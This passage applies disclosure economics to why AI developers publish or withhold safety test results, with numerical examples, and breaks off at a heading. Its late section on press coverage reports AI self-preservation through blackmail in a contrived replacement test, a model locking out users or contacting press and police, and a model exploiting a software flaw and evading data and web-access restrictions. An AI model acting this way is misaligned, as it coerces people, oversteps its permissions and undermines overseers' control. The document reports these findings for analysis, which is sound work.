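Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a paper published the following year, studied disclosure that costs the sender something. This cost corresponds to a flat k. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition for the lowest score, T, that a developer is willing to publish:

T − k = the average score of developers below T

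The left side is what a developer with a score of T nets by publishing, and the right side is what it gets by staying silent. When scores are spread evenly from 0 upward, the average score below T is T/2, so T = 2k.

With k = 10, developers below 20 stay silent and readers value them at 10. A developer with a score of 15 would net only 5 by publishing, less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. One with a score of 30 nets 20 by publishing, so it publishes. Readers can no longer tell a 3 from a 17, but they know that both are below 20. Because the weak developers pool only with each other, a modest dislike of disclosure hides little that a customer would need to know to choose between a good developer and a bad one.

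A larger k extends the pool to developers with higher scores. At k = 30, every developer scoring below 60 stays silent, including some that are better than average. At k = 50, even a developer with a perfect score would net only 50 by publishing, the same as it would get if everyone stayed silent, so from that point on nobody publishes. More generally, Smith shows that disclosure stops once the cost reaches the difference between the best possible result and the average.

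That difference can be small. If scores ranged evenly from 80 to 100, the average would be 90, and a k of 10 would keep every developer from publishing, not just the bottom fifth. Developers therefore have little reason to publish results from a test on which most models do well, even if everyone could verify the scores.

Developers as a group gain nothing from publishing in this model. Readers' valuations average 50 however many developers publish, because each one that reveals a high score lowers readers' valuation of those that stay silent. With k = 10, four-fifths of developers pay 10 each, and the average payoff falls to 42. A developer that did not yet know its score would therefore prefer to commit to staying silent. Jovanovic concluded that markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal, but he warned that this seemed to depend on special features of his model, particularly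 the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

The cost may also fall with time, since details of how a developer built and tested a model are presumably worth less to competitors a year later. Zhu suggests in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that a falling cost could help explain why companies delay some of their accounting reports. If k fell from 10 to 5, developers with scores between 10 and 20 would publish after all. A late report would then be a sign of a fairly weak result, though not one of the worst.

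### Can readers learn from anything else?

A developer that does not publish its test results may reveal its safety record in another way. Grossman considered products whose quality is too expensive to prove but whose failures anyone can observe, such as cars that break down. Sellers of such products can offer a warranty. If buyers dislike risk and cannot cause the failure themselves, they treat anything less than a full warranty as an attempt to mislead them, so even sellers of poor products offer a full warranty. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate customers for specified failures, but this would work only for harms that outsiders can trace to the model and that the company can afford to pay for.

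Buyers can also infer a product's safety from its price. Daughety and Reinganum (2006), in *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, model a firm that knows whether its product is safe and can either pay to disclose this or signal it through the price. If the firm bears little liability for accidents, a safe product costs more to make and a high price signals safety. If the firm bears a lot of liability, the safe product may cost less to supply, and then a low price usually signals safety. A firm with an unsafe product never pays to disclose, because buyers identify it anyway.

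In that model, silence about safety does not lead to pooling. But this result holds only if the cost of supplying the product depends on its safety, and models of disclosure usually assume that it does not. Safeguards add to the cost of running an AI model, but so many other things affect its price that a customer would struggle to infer much about safety from the price. Daughety and Reinganum also find that a small group of buyers who always assume that a product is safe weakens the incentive to disclose.

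### When readers doubt that a result exists

Developers may still withhold results even if publishing is free. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asked why managers withhold information whose release would not affect the company's future earnings. In one explanation, which Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed in 1988, investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything. A manager with nothing to report cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have nothing to report.

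Let p be the share of developers that have no test results, and suppose that their true records are average. With scores from 0 to 100 and k = 0, the value of silence, P, satisfies:

p(50 − P) = (1 − p)P²/200

If half of developers have no results, P is about 41. Every developer with a score below 41 stays silent, so about 29% of the silent developers are hiding a poor score and the rest have no results. Even a little doubt about whether a developer has results helps those with low scores. P is about 24 if one developer in ten has no results, and still about 9 if only one in a hundred has none.

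In this model, the pool contains both weak and strong developers, but the strong ones haven't measured their own safety. Smith proves that the threshold for publication is always below the average, so a developer with an above-average score always publishes it. By contrast, when the harm from revealing confidential information is large enough, developers that know they are good also withhold their results.

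Smith suggests a rough way to decide which explanation applies. When a company obviously has the information, as with the earnings of its own divisions, the cost of disclosure is the more likely reason for silence. Outsiders' doubt about whether the information exists is a more plausible explanation for something like a drug trial, whose results arrive at unpredictable times. Leading AI developers plainly test their models, so such doubt is a poor explanation for withholding a whole report, as Google at first did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is more plausible for a single test, since outsiders often do not know whether a developer ran it.

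A developer may also choose not to find out how safe its product is. Daughety and Reinganum describe earlier work by Polinsky and Shavell in which a firm decides whether to investigate its product's safety. When investigation is free and the firm bears no liability, suspicious customers push it to investigate and publish what it finds. When investigation is costly, a silent firm may know that its product is unsafe or may never have checked.

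### When the confidentiality cost is private

Suppose now that every developer has a score, but half have k = 0 and half have k = 30. The cost is unrelated to the score, and readers do not know which developers have which cost. A developer with no cost stays silent if its score is below P, while a secretive one stays silent if its score is below P + 30. P equals the average score of all the silent developers only when it is about 21, so the silent group includes secretive developers with scores up to about 51.

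If readers knew how much each developer disliked disclosure, they would judge the two groups separately. Every developer with no dislike of disclosure would publish its score. Secretive developers scoring below 60 would stay silent, and readers would value them at 30. When readers don't know which developers are secretive, a developer with a score of 5 and no dislike of disclosure can stay silent and be valued at 21 instead of 5, because readers may mistake it for a secretive developer with a score of 45. Silent secretive developers are then also valued at 21 instead of 30, so those scoring between 51 and 60 publish.

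In this example, hidden variation in costs also leads more developers to stay silent. About 36% stay silent when some have a cost of 0 and others 30, compared with 30% if every developer had the average cost of 15.

If the secretive half had a k of about 59 or more, none of them would publish, and silence would be worth about 41. It is worth the same when half of developers have no results, because readers learn equally little from a developer that will never publish and one that has nothing to publish.

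Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, build a general theory on this equivalence. Their equation for the value of silence is:

P = E(x | x < P + c)

Here x is the sender's true value and c is its private cost of disclosure, which plays the same role as k. The right side is the average value of all senders for whom publishing is not worth the cost. P appears on both sides because the value of silence both affects and depends on who stays silent.

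Different assumptions about c reproduce the earlier models. If c is always zero, everyone discloses. If c is the same positive number for every sender, the equation gives the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If c is zero for some senders and infinite for others, it gives the model of Dye and of Jung and Kwon. The equation also covers George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which c is a fixed fraction of x, keeping a good car corresponds to disclosure, and selling it at the common price corresponds to silence. Finally, c is negative if a sender benefits from publishing or is penalized for silence, and minus infinity if the law requires disclosure.

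Bertomeu and colleagues also find that more senders disclose when their true values become more spread out while costs stay the same, because the good ones have more to gain. Greater uncertainty about costs reduces disclosure, at least when costs follow a normal distribution and either their average is low or the uncertainty is already large.

### A positive cost may not be enough

Bertomeu and colleagues show that a cost of disclosure isn't always enough to keep bad news hidden, though accounts of these models often assume it is. If the worst possible value is zero, an equilibrium with full disclosure exists as long as no sender's cost exceeds its value. A flat cost of k = 10 fails this condition in the example with scores from 0 to 100, because a developer with a score of 3 would net −7 by publishing and would do better to stay silent, even if readers then assumed its score was 0.

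But suppose the cost is 40% of the score, perhaps because a stronger developer reveals more that is worth copying. The average cost is then 20. Every developer publishes, whereas a flat cost of 20 would stop those scoring below 40. A developer with a score of 3 loses 1.2 by publishing and nets 1.8, which is better than being taken for a zero. A developer with a perfect score nets 60, more than the 50 it would get if no one published.

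If the cost rises to 60% of the score, a perfect score is worth only 40 after the cost. Universal silence then becomes an equilibrium, and full disclosure remains one if readers take silence as proof of a zero. So in this example, a small change in the cost can determine whether universal silence is possible.

Even if verification has a flat cost, full disclosure is possible when senders can publicly spend money on something that proves nothing. With k = 10, a developer with a score of 6 could spend 6 on an unverifiable exercise, and readers could infer its score from the amount. It would net zero, just as it would if it stayed silent and readers assumed the worst. Developers with scores above 10 would pay for real verification. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would coordinate on this outcome, because it leaves all the weak senders with nothing.

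Whether a publishing cost keeps anyone silent also depends on how results are distributed. A sender compares the cost of publishing with the gap between its own value and the average of everyone worse. When scores start at 0, that gap shrinks toward zero at the bottom of the range, so any flat cost keeps some senders silent. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example using the Laplace distribution, in which very bad outcomes are more common than under a normal distribution. However bad a sender's result is, the average of those still worse is at least one unit lower. If disclosure costs less than one unit, every sender publishes to avoid being grouped with those below it.

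Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha (2026), in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, find the opposite in a model in which forecasters can pay to certify how recent their information is. Very old information is almost equally useless whatever its exact age, so the difference in usefulness between one age and the next shrinks toward zero as information gets older. If there is no limit to how old information can be, any positive certification cost prevents full disclosure.

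AI safety could resemble either case. On a test scored from 0 to 100, the weakest models' scores are close together. But if readers care about the harm a model might cause, an undisclosed result could be far worse than a poor one, and readers might punish silence heavily enough to make almost everyone publish. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however, which weakens the effect of a heavy tail on its decision about whether to publish.

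### Several equilibria at the same cost

When scores are spread evenly and k is flat, there is only one equilibrium, but an industry made up of distinct groups may have several. Bertomeu and colleagues consider a population in which disclosure costs 3 and firms' values cluster around 2.7 for about a third of firms and around 7.4 for the rest. This population has three possible equilibria, in which the value of silence is about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8.

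At 2.9, firms publish if they are worth more than 5.9, so almost all of the weaker group stays silent and almost all of the stronger group publishes. At 5.8, firms publish only if they are worth more than 8.8, so nearly everyone in both groups stays silent. As in Spence's model, the outcome depends on how readers interpret silence. The equilibrium between these two is an implausible guide to behavior because a higher cost leads to more disclosure in it.

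To choose among the equilibria, Bertomeu and colleagues use a refinement called neologism-proofness, which the economist Joseph Farrell introduced in 1993. Suppose investors value silent firms at 2.9. A firm could announce that it should be valued like a silent firm in the equilibrium where that value is 5.8. Exactly the firms that would be silent in that other equilibrium gain from making this announcement. If investors work this out, they should value those firms at 5.8, so the announcement is credible and the refinement rules out the original equilibrium.

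This refinement always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure, so it rejects full disclosure whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists. Smith gives a related reason to expect more silence, because firms that stay silent in two equilibria get more in the one with the higher threshold, and no firm is worse off there. The undefeated-equilibrium rule favored pooled silence in Spence's model on similar grounds. Verifiable results thus prevent readers from misunderstanding a report, but readers can still interpret silence in different ways.

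### An estimate from earnings forecasts

Companies' forecasts of their own earnings offer a test of these models. If every company had the same disclosure cost, or if the only obstacle to disclosure were that some companies lacked information, no company would publish a forecast below a certain level. But companies often publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by letting the cost vary between companies, so that some publish almost any forecast and others almost none.

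They estimate the distribution of costs from 19,060 annual observations, comparing companies' decisions to forecast with the earnings they later reported. They measure everything relative to analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of actual earnings. The average cost is 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. Managers' news varies much less, with a standard deviation of 0.65.

A company's decision to publish therefore depends much more on its private cost of publishing than on how good its news is. A company whose earnings match analysts' expectations is estimated to issue a forecast about 34% of the time, and one whose earnings are a standard deviation better does so only about 38% of the time. Investors so have little reason to think badly of silence, and the estimated value of a silent company is just 0.11 below the average.

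If AI developers' confidentiality costs varied this much relative to their safety records, readers would learn little from a developer's silence, and weak developers could hide among many better ones that also stayed silent. But the estimated cost includes everything that influences disclosure apart from the news itself. Smith notes that managers may publish bad news to avoid lawsuits or to gain a reputation for candor, and these motives lower the estimated cost.

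The estimate also assumes that a company's cost is unrelated to its news. When Bertomeu and colleagues relax this assumption, the data no longer determine a single average cost, and if the correlation is strongly positive, the average could even be negative. No one could currently repeat the exercise for AI. Companies eventually report their earnings whether or not they issued a forecast, so researchers can see what the silent ones withheld, but there is no comparable figure for the safety record of an AI developer that publishes nothing.

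## What if a developer dislikes being known about?

So far, a developer has lost k if it publishes and nothing if it stays silent, even when outsiders can infer its results from its silence. But a developer may care less about the act of publishing than about what outsiders know. Silence then protects it only if outsiders learn nothing from that silence, which depends on what other developers do.

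Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2014), in *Perception Games and Privacy*, study this kind of preference. They separate three reasons for wanting privacy. People may feel embarrassed at being watched, even by someone who learns nothing new. They may fear that others will use the information against them later. Or they may object to the conclusions others draw about them. The embarrassment works much like a fixed penalty, and the model deals with the other two reasons.

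### Perception games

In a perception game, a player acts and an observer only watches. The player has a type, t, and chooses an action, a. The observer starts with a prior belief about the type, sees the action and forms a new belief, μ, using Bayes' rule where it applies. The player's payoff is u(t, a, μ), so it depends directly on what the observer believes. In Spence's model, by contrast, workers care about an employer's beliefs only because those beliefs determine their wages.

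Gradwohl and Smorodinsky define two ways of valuing privacy:

- An anonymity-seeking player is best off, whatever it does, if the observer's belief stays at the prior.
- An identification-averse player is worst off, whatever it does, if the observer becomes certain of its true type.

Suppose competitors think there is an 80% chance that a developer trains its models by method A, when it uses method B. An anonymity-seeking developer wants them to keep that estimate, while one that is only identification-averse may prefer that they become certain of A.

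The paper's main example concerns Alice, who is equally likely to hold left-wing or right-wing views and reads one of two political blogs, L or R. Reading the blog that matches her views is worth 1 to her, and reading the other is worth 0. She loses nothing if the observer still thinks both views equally likely, and 1 if the observer becomes certain of either. If p is the probability the observer puts on her being left-wing, her payoff is:

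(1 if the blog matches her views, otherwise 0) − 2|p − 0.5|

The game has three equilibria. In the truthful one, Alice reads the blog she likes, gains 1 from it and loses 1 through exposure, for a total of 0. Switching blogs would leave her with −1, because the observer would be just as certain about her, though wrong.

In another equilibrium, Alice reads R whatever her views, and the observer would take reading L as proof that she was left-wing. A right-wing Alice gets 1. A left-wing Alice gets 0 and would also get 0 by switching to L, so she has no reason to switch. The remaining equilibrium is the same with the blogs reversed.

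Choosing by coin toss is not an equilibrium, though Alice might like it because it would reveal nothing and give her 0.5 on average. If the observer expected a coin toss, she could read her favorite blog every time without giving anything away.

If exposure lowers Alice's payoff by 3 instead of 1, the truthful equilibrium survives, because her favorite blog gives her −2 and the other would give her −3. She would do better in either pooling equilibrium, but she cannot reach one alone while the observer treats each blog as proof of a particular view. In the earlier models, a large enough flat penalty always led to silence, but here pooling isn't guaranteed however much she dislikes exposure.

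### When is pooling possible?

In full pooling, every type takes the same action. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky prove (Theorem 2) that, for an anonymity-seeking player, full pooling is an equilibrium if and only if at least one action is potentially optimal for every type. They call an action potentially optimal for a type unless some other action is better for that type no matter what the observer would believe after each.

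The proof is short. If no action is potentially optimal for every type, then for any action the types might share, some type would always do better with another. If such an action exists, suppose every type takes it. The observer then learns nothing, which is what every type likes best. Suppose also that the observer would respond to any other action with a belief that makes that action unattractive. Potential optimality guarantees that such a belief exists, so no type deviates.

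Theorem 3 gives the corresponding condition for an identification-averse player. Full pooling is an equilibrium if and only if there is an action that every type likes at least as much while anonymous as it likes any other action with its true type exposed. If exposure lowered Alice's payoff by at most 0.9, a left-wing Alice would get at least 0.1 from reading L, whatever the observer concluded. She would get 0 from reading R anonymously, so the two types could not pool on R. Pooling requires exposure to reduce each type's payoff by at least as much as conforming does.

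Neither theorem shows that pooling is likely. The truthful outcome in Alice's game is also an equilibrium. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds an even wider range of outcomes when senders hold verifiable evidence but may not want their type known, such as a buyer who would be charged more if she revealed how much she values a product. Under certain continuity conditions, nearly any set of payoffs that some rule for releasing information could produce also arises in an equilibrium where disclosure is voluntary.

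There is some reason to expect pooling when everyone values anonymity. If exposure lowers Alice's payoff by 3, she does better in either pooling equilibrium than in the truthful one, whatever her views. The intuitive criterion does not rule out these pooling equilibria, because a left-wing Alice gains nothing by proving that she is left-wing. She and a right-wing Alice would still disagree about which blog to pool on.

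### Openness does not prove indifference

Mark Zuckerberg once defended a change to Facebook's default privacy settings by arguing that people had become comfortable sharing more information. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky use their Theorem 4 to show why people's behavior may not support that conclusion.

In this theorem, a type has two parts: a fact that others might learn, such as a person's location, and how much the person minds their learning it. Each possible action is the favorite of people for whom one particular fact is true. The theorem also assumes that people gain more from taking their favorite action than they would gain in privacy from being mistaken for someone else. Under these conditions, full separation is the only equilibrium if the share of people who do not care what others believe reaches some threshold below 100%.

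In Alice's game, for example, suppose that 70% of people with each view do not care who knows it, and that the rest lose 3 if they are exposed. If the left-wingers who value privacy all read R, they make up about 23% of its readers. Each of them then loses about 1.6 in privacy, which is better than the −2 they would get from reading L. If 90% of people do not care, left-wingers make up only 9% of R's readers, and each loses about 2.5 by reading it. Left-wingers who value privacy then do better to read L, even though it reveals their views. In this example, the truthful outcome is the only equilibrium once more than 80% of people do not care.

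Gradwohl and Smorodinsky describe this as a tyranny of the majority. People who do not mind exposure make every action informative, so those who do mind have no action that would conceal them.

A developer that publishes long safety reports may dislike being known about as much as one that publishes nothing. If most of its competitors publish whenever their results are good, readers would learn about as much from its silence as from a report. Counting reports therefore cannot show how much developers value confidentiality. If a few companies became more secretive, others might stop publishing too, even if their own preferences had not changed.

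However, silence may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. As in the earlier models, a secretive developer can still hide if enough other developers, both strong and weak, stay silent for unrelated reasons.

### Do AI developers fit the model?

Theorems 2 and 3 require every type to value privacy, and they fail if only one type does. This requirement probably does not hold for safety records. Gradwohl and Smorodinsky distinguish privacy from esteem, where types are ranked and everyone wants to pass for the best. Those near the top are then glad to be identified. A strong developer usually wants customers and regulators to know how safe its models are, so only a weak developer reliably dislikes being identified.

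A developer could have both motives. In the earlier Spence example, a developer gains 10 if readers are certain it is strong, half of developers are strong, and a testing programme of extent e costs a strong developer e and a weak one 2e. Here, an exposure cost, h, replaces the flat cost, k. A developer bears all of h if readers become certain about its record, even wrongly, and none of it if they still think it equally likely to be strong or weak. In between, the cost rises in proportion to their certainty.

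A strong developer gets 10 − h before the cost of testing if readers recognize its strength, and 5 if they think it is average. It prefers anonymity only if h is above 5. Pooled silence survives the intuitive criterion when h is at least 5, the same threshold as for k.

Under separation, by contrast, readers take silence as proof of weakness, so a weak developer bears the exposure cost h whether it publishes nothing or successfully imitates a strong developer. h therefore doesn't deter imitation, and the strong developer needs a programme of 5 however large h is. The strong developer can't escape h by staying silent either, because readers would then be certain that it was weak, so it publishes even if it hates being known about.

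| | Cost of publishing (k = 6) | Cost of being known (h = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest programme that deters imitation | 2 | 5 |
| Strong developer's payoff from publishing that programme | 2 | −1 |
| Its payoff from silence, if readers take silence as proof of weakness | 0 | −6 |
| Does pooled silence survive the intuitive criterion? | Yes | Yes |
| Largest programme weak developers would match to avoid being identified | None | 5.5 |

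The two costs have opposite effects on pooled publication. With a flat cost of 6, a weak developer would rather let readers identify it than publish a look-alike report. With an exposure cost of 6, the look-alike report keeps the weak developer unknown, so it will spend more on the report. Once h is at least 5, the pool survives D1, because the strong developer no longer wants to stand out by publishing slightly more.

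These results change if only accurate beliefs harm the developer. A weak developer then avoids the harm h by passing for strong, so deterring imitation requires a programme of (10 + h)/2. A strong developer can also avoid h by staying silent, so that readers think it is weak. Together, these effects make separation fail once h exceeds about 3.3.

For some facts, such as the location of a security weakness, it is more plausible that every developer wants privacy and that harm comes only from others learning the truth. Wherever a developer's filters fail, it has reason to hide the location, and an attacker who looks in the wrong place does it little damage. The same is probably true of training methods, because a competitor gains little from a false idea of how a company built its model. Unreleased capabilities fit less well, because a company may want to hide them from rivals but hint at them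 to investors.

If no developer gains much by being specific about these facts, then under Theorem 3 they can all describe their filters and methods in the same general terms. Similar wording there doesn't necessarily mean that developers are hiding poor safety results. Anthropic gave two reasons for removing text from its sabotage report, misuse and commercial sensitivity, and both concern facts of this kind.

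But a strong developer may be unable to prove its safety without revealing such facts. For example, readers might not trust a good score unless the developer explained how it trained the model and ran the test. Its wish to protect the method then discourages it from publishing the score, much as k does. The developer may therefore pool with weaker ones on safety even though it wants readers to know its record.

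### Privacy without a taste for it

People may want privacy for its own sake or because of what others would do with the information. *Perception Games and Privacy* allows for either motive but puts the preference directly into the payoff. Deriving the preference from people's other aims instead can lead to different predictions about who stays silent. *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, a study of consumers' personal data, finds that who shares depends on how both kinds of preference vary and how closely they are related, so the people with the most favorable data are not necessarily the ones who share it.

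Daughety and Reinganum (2010) explain why people might want privacy even if they don't value it for its own sake. In their model, each person decides how much to do of some activity, such as giving to charity or contributing to open-source software. Higher types want to do more, and others think better of people they believe to be higher types. If nobody can see what anyone else does, each person does the amount they like best and is assumed to be average. If everyone can see, all but the lowest type do more than they would like, because lower types would otherwise imitate them. Observers still identify each person's type correctly, so the extra effort gives nobody a better reputation than they would have if their type were simply known.

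In this model, people who act differently can still become indistinguishable. Similarly, two AI developers that both keep their safety work private might do very different amounts of it.

Daughety and Reinganum also let people choose whether to make their actions visible, with no direct penalty for doing so. There is always an equilibrium in which everyone does, as unraveling suggests. But people who make an action visible have to inflate it, and this indirect penalty can support another equilibrium in which some or all people choose privacy. If types are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the weight people put on others' opinion of them is 1, the paper's formulas imply an equilibrium in which people below about 0.47 keep their actions private. If the weight is 3, there is an equilibrium in which nobody makes an action visible. People care more about being well thought of in this case, but they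 also lose more by competing for a good opinion.

Safety testing might work similarly. A developer that opens its testing programme to outsiders may feel it has to add tests to look thorough, beyond those it finds useful. Even a strong developer that would like recognition might then prefer to keep its testing private. But the extra testing may still be worthwhile. In the model, society is better off with visible actions if the activity benefits others enough to justify the additional effort.

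Companies may also want secrecy because it reduces competition. *Competition and Confidentiality* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2004) models two firms whose products may be safe or unsafe. Confidential settlements with injured customers keep each firm's safety record from the public and from its rival. A safe firm signals its safety by charging a price too high for an unsafe firm to want to copy. Each firm expects that its rival may charge this high price, so both can charge more than they otherwise would.

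To illustrate, suppose that half of firms are safe and that customers bear the whole cost of any harm. An unsafe product costs a customer 1 more in expected harm, and a safe one costs 0.4 more to make. Customers also have brand preferences, worth up to 1 in favor of either firm. The paper's formulas then give the following profits, divided by the total number of customers in the market:

| Firm and its rival | Safety known to all | Safety confidential |
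|---|---|---|
| Safe firm, unsafe rival | 0.72 | 0.30 |
| Safe firm, safe rival | 0.50 | 1.39 |
| Unsafe firm, unsafe rival | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Unsafe firm, safe rival | 0.32 | 1.24 |

Confidentiality hurts only a safe firm with an unsafe rival. That firm's high price reduces its market share from 60% to 11%, so customers buy more of the unsafe product. But a safe firm that does not know whether its rival is safe expects to earn 0.84 under confidentiality and 0.61 under openness. So even a safe firm may favor confidentiality for the whole industry. In a related model, *Imperfect Competition and Quality Signaling* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) finds that low-quality firms always earn more when customers do not know quality in advance.

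In Daughety and Reinganum's 2004 model, neither firm's preference for secrecy leads to pooling, because customers can infer safety from price. They did not analyze pooling equilibria, noting that these often fail refinements. The profits from secrecy also depend on competition, and a monopolist would prefer openness unless confidentiality weakened lawsuits against it enough. The price of an AI model reveals little about its safety, so the same commercial motive for secrecy could leave AI customers unable to tell safer developers from less safe ones.

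A company can also share information with one partner while keeping it from everyone else. *To reveal or not to reveal* (Augenblick and Bodoh-Creed, 2018) models two parties that want to find out whether they match while revealing as little as possible if they don't. Its example is two firms considering a merger, each of which would want its information to stay private if the deal failed. The model assumes a penalty that depends on how accurate the other party's beliefs become, rather than deriving it from what that party would do with the information.

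When the parties can send only limited signals, they all prefer to reveal their traits one at a time, in an order that depends on how sensitive each trait is, not how rare it is. Revealing a rare trait gives away more, but it also rules out more partners, who then learn nothing further. Two AI developers negotiating an exchange of safety results could do the same, and might come to know each other's records well while the public still could not tell the two developers apart.

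## What changes when the cost is to reputation?

A developer's reputation can suffer in several ways. Readers may conclude that its models are unsafe, or the press may attack it over whatever it publishes. Someone may show that one of its claims was false. It may also attract attention because its competitors have published nothing. Some of these harms make silence more attractive, while others make it less so.

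### When readers think a developer is weak

The exposure cost in the previous example applied whenever readers became certain about a developer's record, good or bad. Most companies mind only a bad reputation. In October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company warned its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, which could make "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" more likely.

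In the earlier Spence example, a developer gains V = 10 if readers are certain it is strong and nothing if they are certain it is weak. Suppose now that a developer they are certain is weak also loses r, perhaps because existing customers leave. If readers think it strong with probability μ, its payoff before the cost of publishing is:

Vμ − r(1 − μ) = (V + r)μ − r

The −r at the end is the same whatever the developer does, so it doesn't affect what the developer chooses. The loss therefore has the same effect as raising the value of a good reputation from V to V + r.

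A cost to reputation makes silence harder to sustain. Under the intuitive criterion, pooled silence now survives only if the flat cost of publishing, k, is at least (1 − λ)(V + r), where λ is the share of strong developers. With λ = 0.5 and r = 10, that threshold rises from 5 to 10. Under undefeated equilibrium, the threshold is (1 − 2λ)(V + r), which doubles from 6 to 12 when λ = 0.2 but stays at zero when at least half of developers are strong. In that case, fear of a bad reputation affects silence only under the intuitive criterion.

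The same fear gives weak developers more reason to imitate strong ones. At k = 0, the programme needed to deter imitation grows from 5 to 10, and the strong developer's payoff falls from 5 to zero, even though readers never think badly of that developer. The largest programme that weak developers will match in pooled publication doubles from 2.5 to 5. A test with a ceiling is also more likely to fail to separate strong developers from weak ones, because without a confidentiality cost the ceiling must now be at least (V + r)/2.

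Developers with the worst records may even behave better in public than those with middling records. *A Theory of Hypocrisy* models people who care about social esteem but for whom misrepresenting themselves has a drawback. Under some conditions, the most despised types act like the most revered, while the types in between do not. An exemplary safety report could likewise come from a developer with an excellent record or from one with a very bad record to hide.

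When scores are verified, developers cannot imitate one another, so only the pressure to publish remains. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose a developer loses one extra point for every point that readers' estimate of its score is below 100. The cutoff below which developers stay silent then falls from 20 to 10 at k = 10, and from 60 to 30 at k = 30.

A penalty that starts abruptly at a threshold score helps less. Suppose customers boycott any developer whose score they expect to be below 15, and a boycotted developer loses 8. With k = 10, developers scoring between 15 and 20 start publishing to avoid the boycott. Those below 15 still don't publish, because publishing their scores would not prevent it.

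A developer may also be harmed by what other companies do. Anthropic's filing lists a serious incident involving any developer's frontier AI among the risks to its business. Such a loss gives a developer a reason to publish or stay silent only if its own report would change how much of the blame it receives.

### Bad press for anyone who publishes

If the press attacks every developer that publishes, whatever the report contains, the damage, b, adds to k. With k = 2 and b = 3, the total is 5, enough to sustain pooled silence when half of developers are strong. With verified scores, the cutoff for publishing becomes 2(k + b), so when k and b are both 10 points, bad press raises the cutoff from 20 to 40.

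If reporters react to the number of faults in a report, the damage to a developer's reputation rises with that number. Suppose that a strong developer's model has 10 serious faults and its testers find 8 of them, while a weak developer's model has 30 and its careless testers find 6. A reader who counts the published faults will rank the weak developer above the strong one.

Such coverage can make publishing cost the strong developer more than the weak one. Suppose each unit of testing costs the strong developer 1 for the work and 2 in damage to its reputation from bad headlines. The weak developer's cost stays at 2 per unit because it words its findings too vaguely to attract headlines. A programme of 5 units, the smallest that would deter imitation, would then cost the strong developer 15, more than the 10 it could gain.

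Silence can then last even if k is zero. With λ = 0.5, a weak developer would gain from an unexpected report of e = 1 if readers thought the probability that it was strong was above 70%, while a strong developer would gain only if that probability was above 80%. Under D1, readers should therefore attribute the report to a weak developer, the opposite of their conclusion in the original example.

### How the press received candid reports

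The best-documented case is the 120-page system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It was Anthropic's first system card to include a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model worked at an invented company and read emails revealing that a newer system would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived". The Axios headline, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), mentioned neither the fiction nor the prompting.

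A second finding caused as much trouble. The model might lock a user out or email the press and the police if the user was doing something seriously wrong and the model had access to a command line and instructions to take initiative. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, included those conditions in his summary but joked that the model would "actively snitch on you". Goldman (2025) writes in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that some people on social media said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

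Goldman worried that the backlash would make other companies less open. Her examples of companies saying little were OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google's delay in publishing one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both came before the Opus 4 headlines, so the headlines cannot have caused them. Both companies also drew criticism, and one governance expert called Google's card "meager". The harm to reputation that matters to a developer is therefore the difference between the bad press it would get for publishing and for saying little.

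Reactions in 2026 were more varied. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos was 244 pages long, and Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026) described it as "fascinating". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticized Anthropic's warnings about what Mythos could do, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

In October, Anthropic's share filing devoted 69,800 words to risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) calls these risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. Companies have to describe their risks when they sell shares, so the filing is weak evidence about voluntary test reports. Still,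 the long disclosure evidently did not satisfy everyone.

Anthropic has continued to publish unflattering findings. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. The company said it wanted to publish such reports more often, between its system cards and risk reports. Perhaps the headlines do little harm to its reputation, or perhaps it values openness enough to accept the harm.

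We cannot tell which from sales figures. Anthropic reported cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July and September, and its growth slowed in the same quarter. But *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown mainly to models that users disliked and to stronger competition, and possibly to seasonal demand. Revenue still rose 45% in three months, and nobody knows how much it would have risen if Anthropic had not reported the incidents.

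Alarming results may not always harm a developer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening findings about what a model can do help advertise it, since a model that can plan and scheme is presumably capable. People who are already worried also see a dangerous ability in the same test where sceptics see a model that did what its testers prompted it to do. So b could be negative for some findings.

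Leicht also suggests why bad press might depend little on how often a model misbehaves. A 1% rate of misbehavior makes almost as good a headline as a 50% rate. Strong and weak developers that published the same test would then receive similar coverage. Testing this would require comparing reactions to candid reports from developers with different records, but most of the well-known examples come from Anthropic. The developers that most feared the headlines may have published nothing, so the visible cases probably understate how much bad press deters other developers from publishing.

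### When someone exposes a false report

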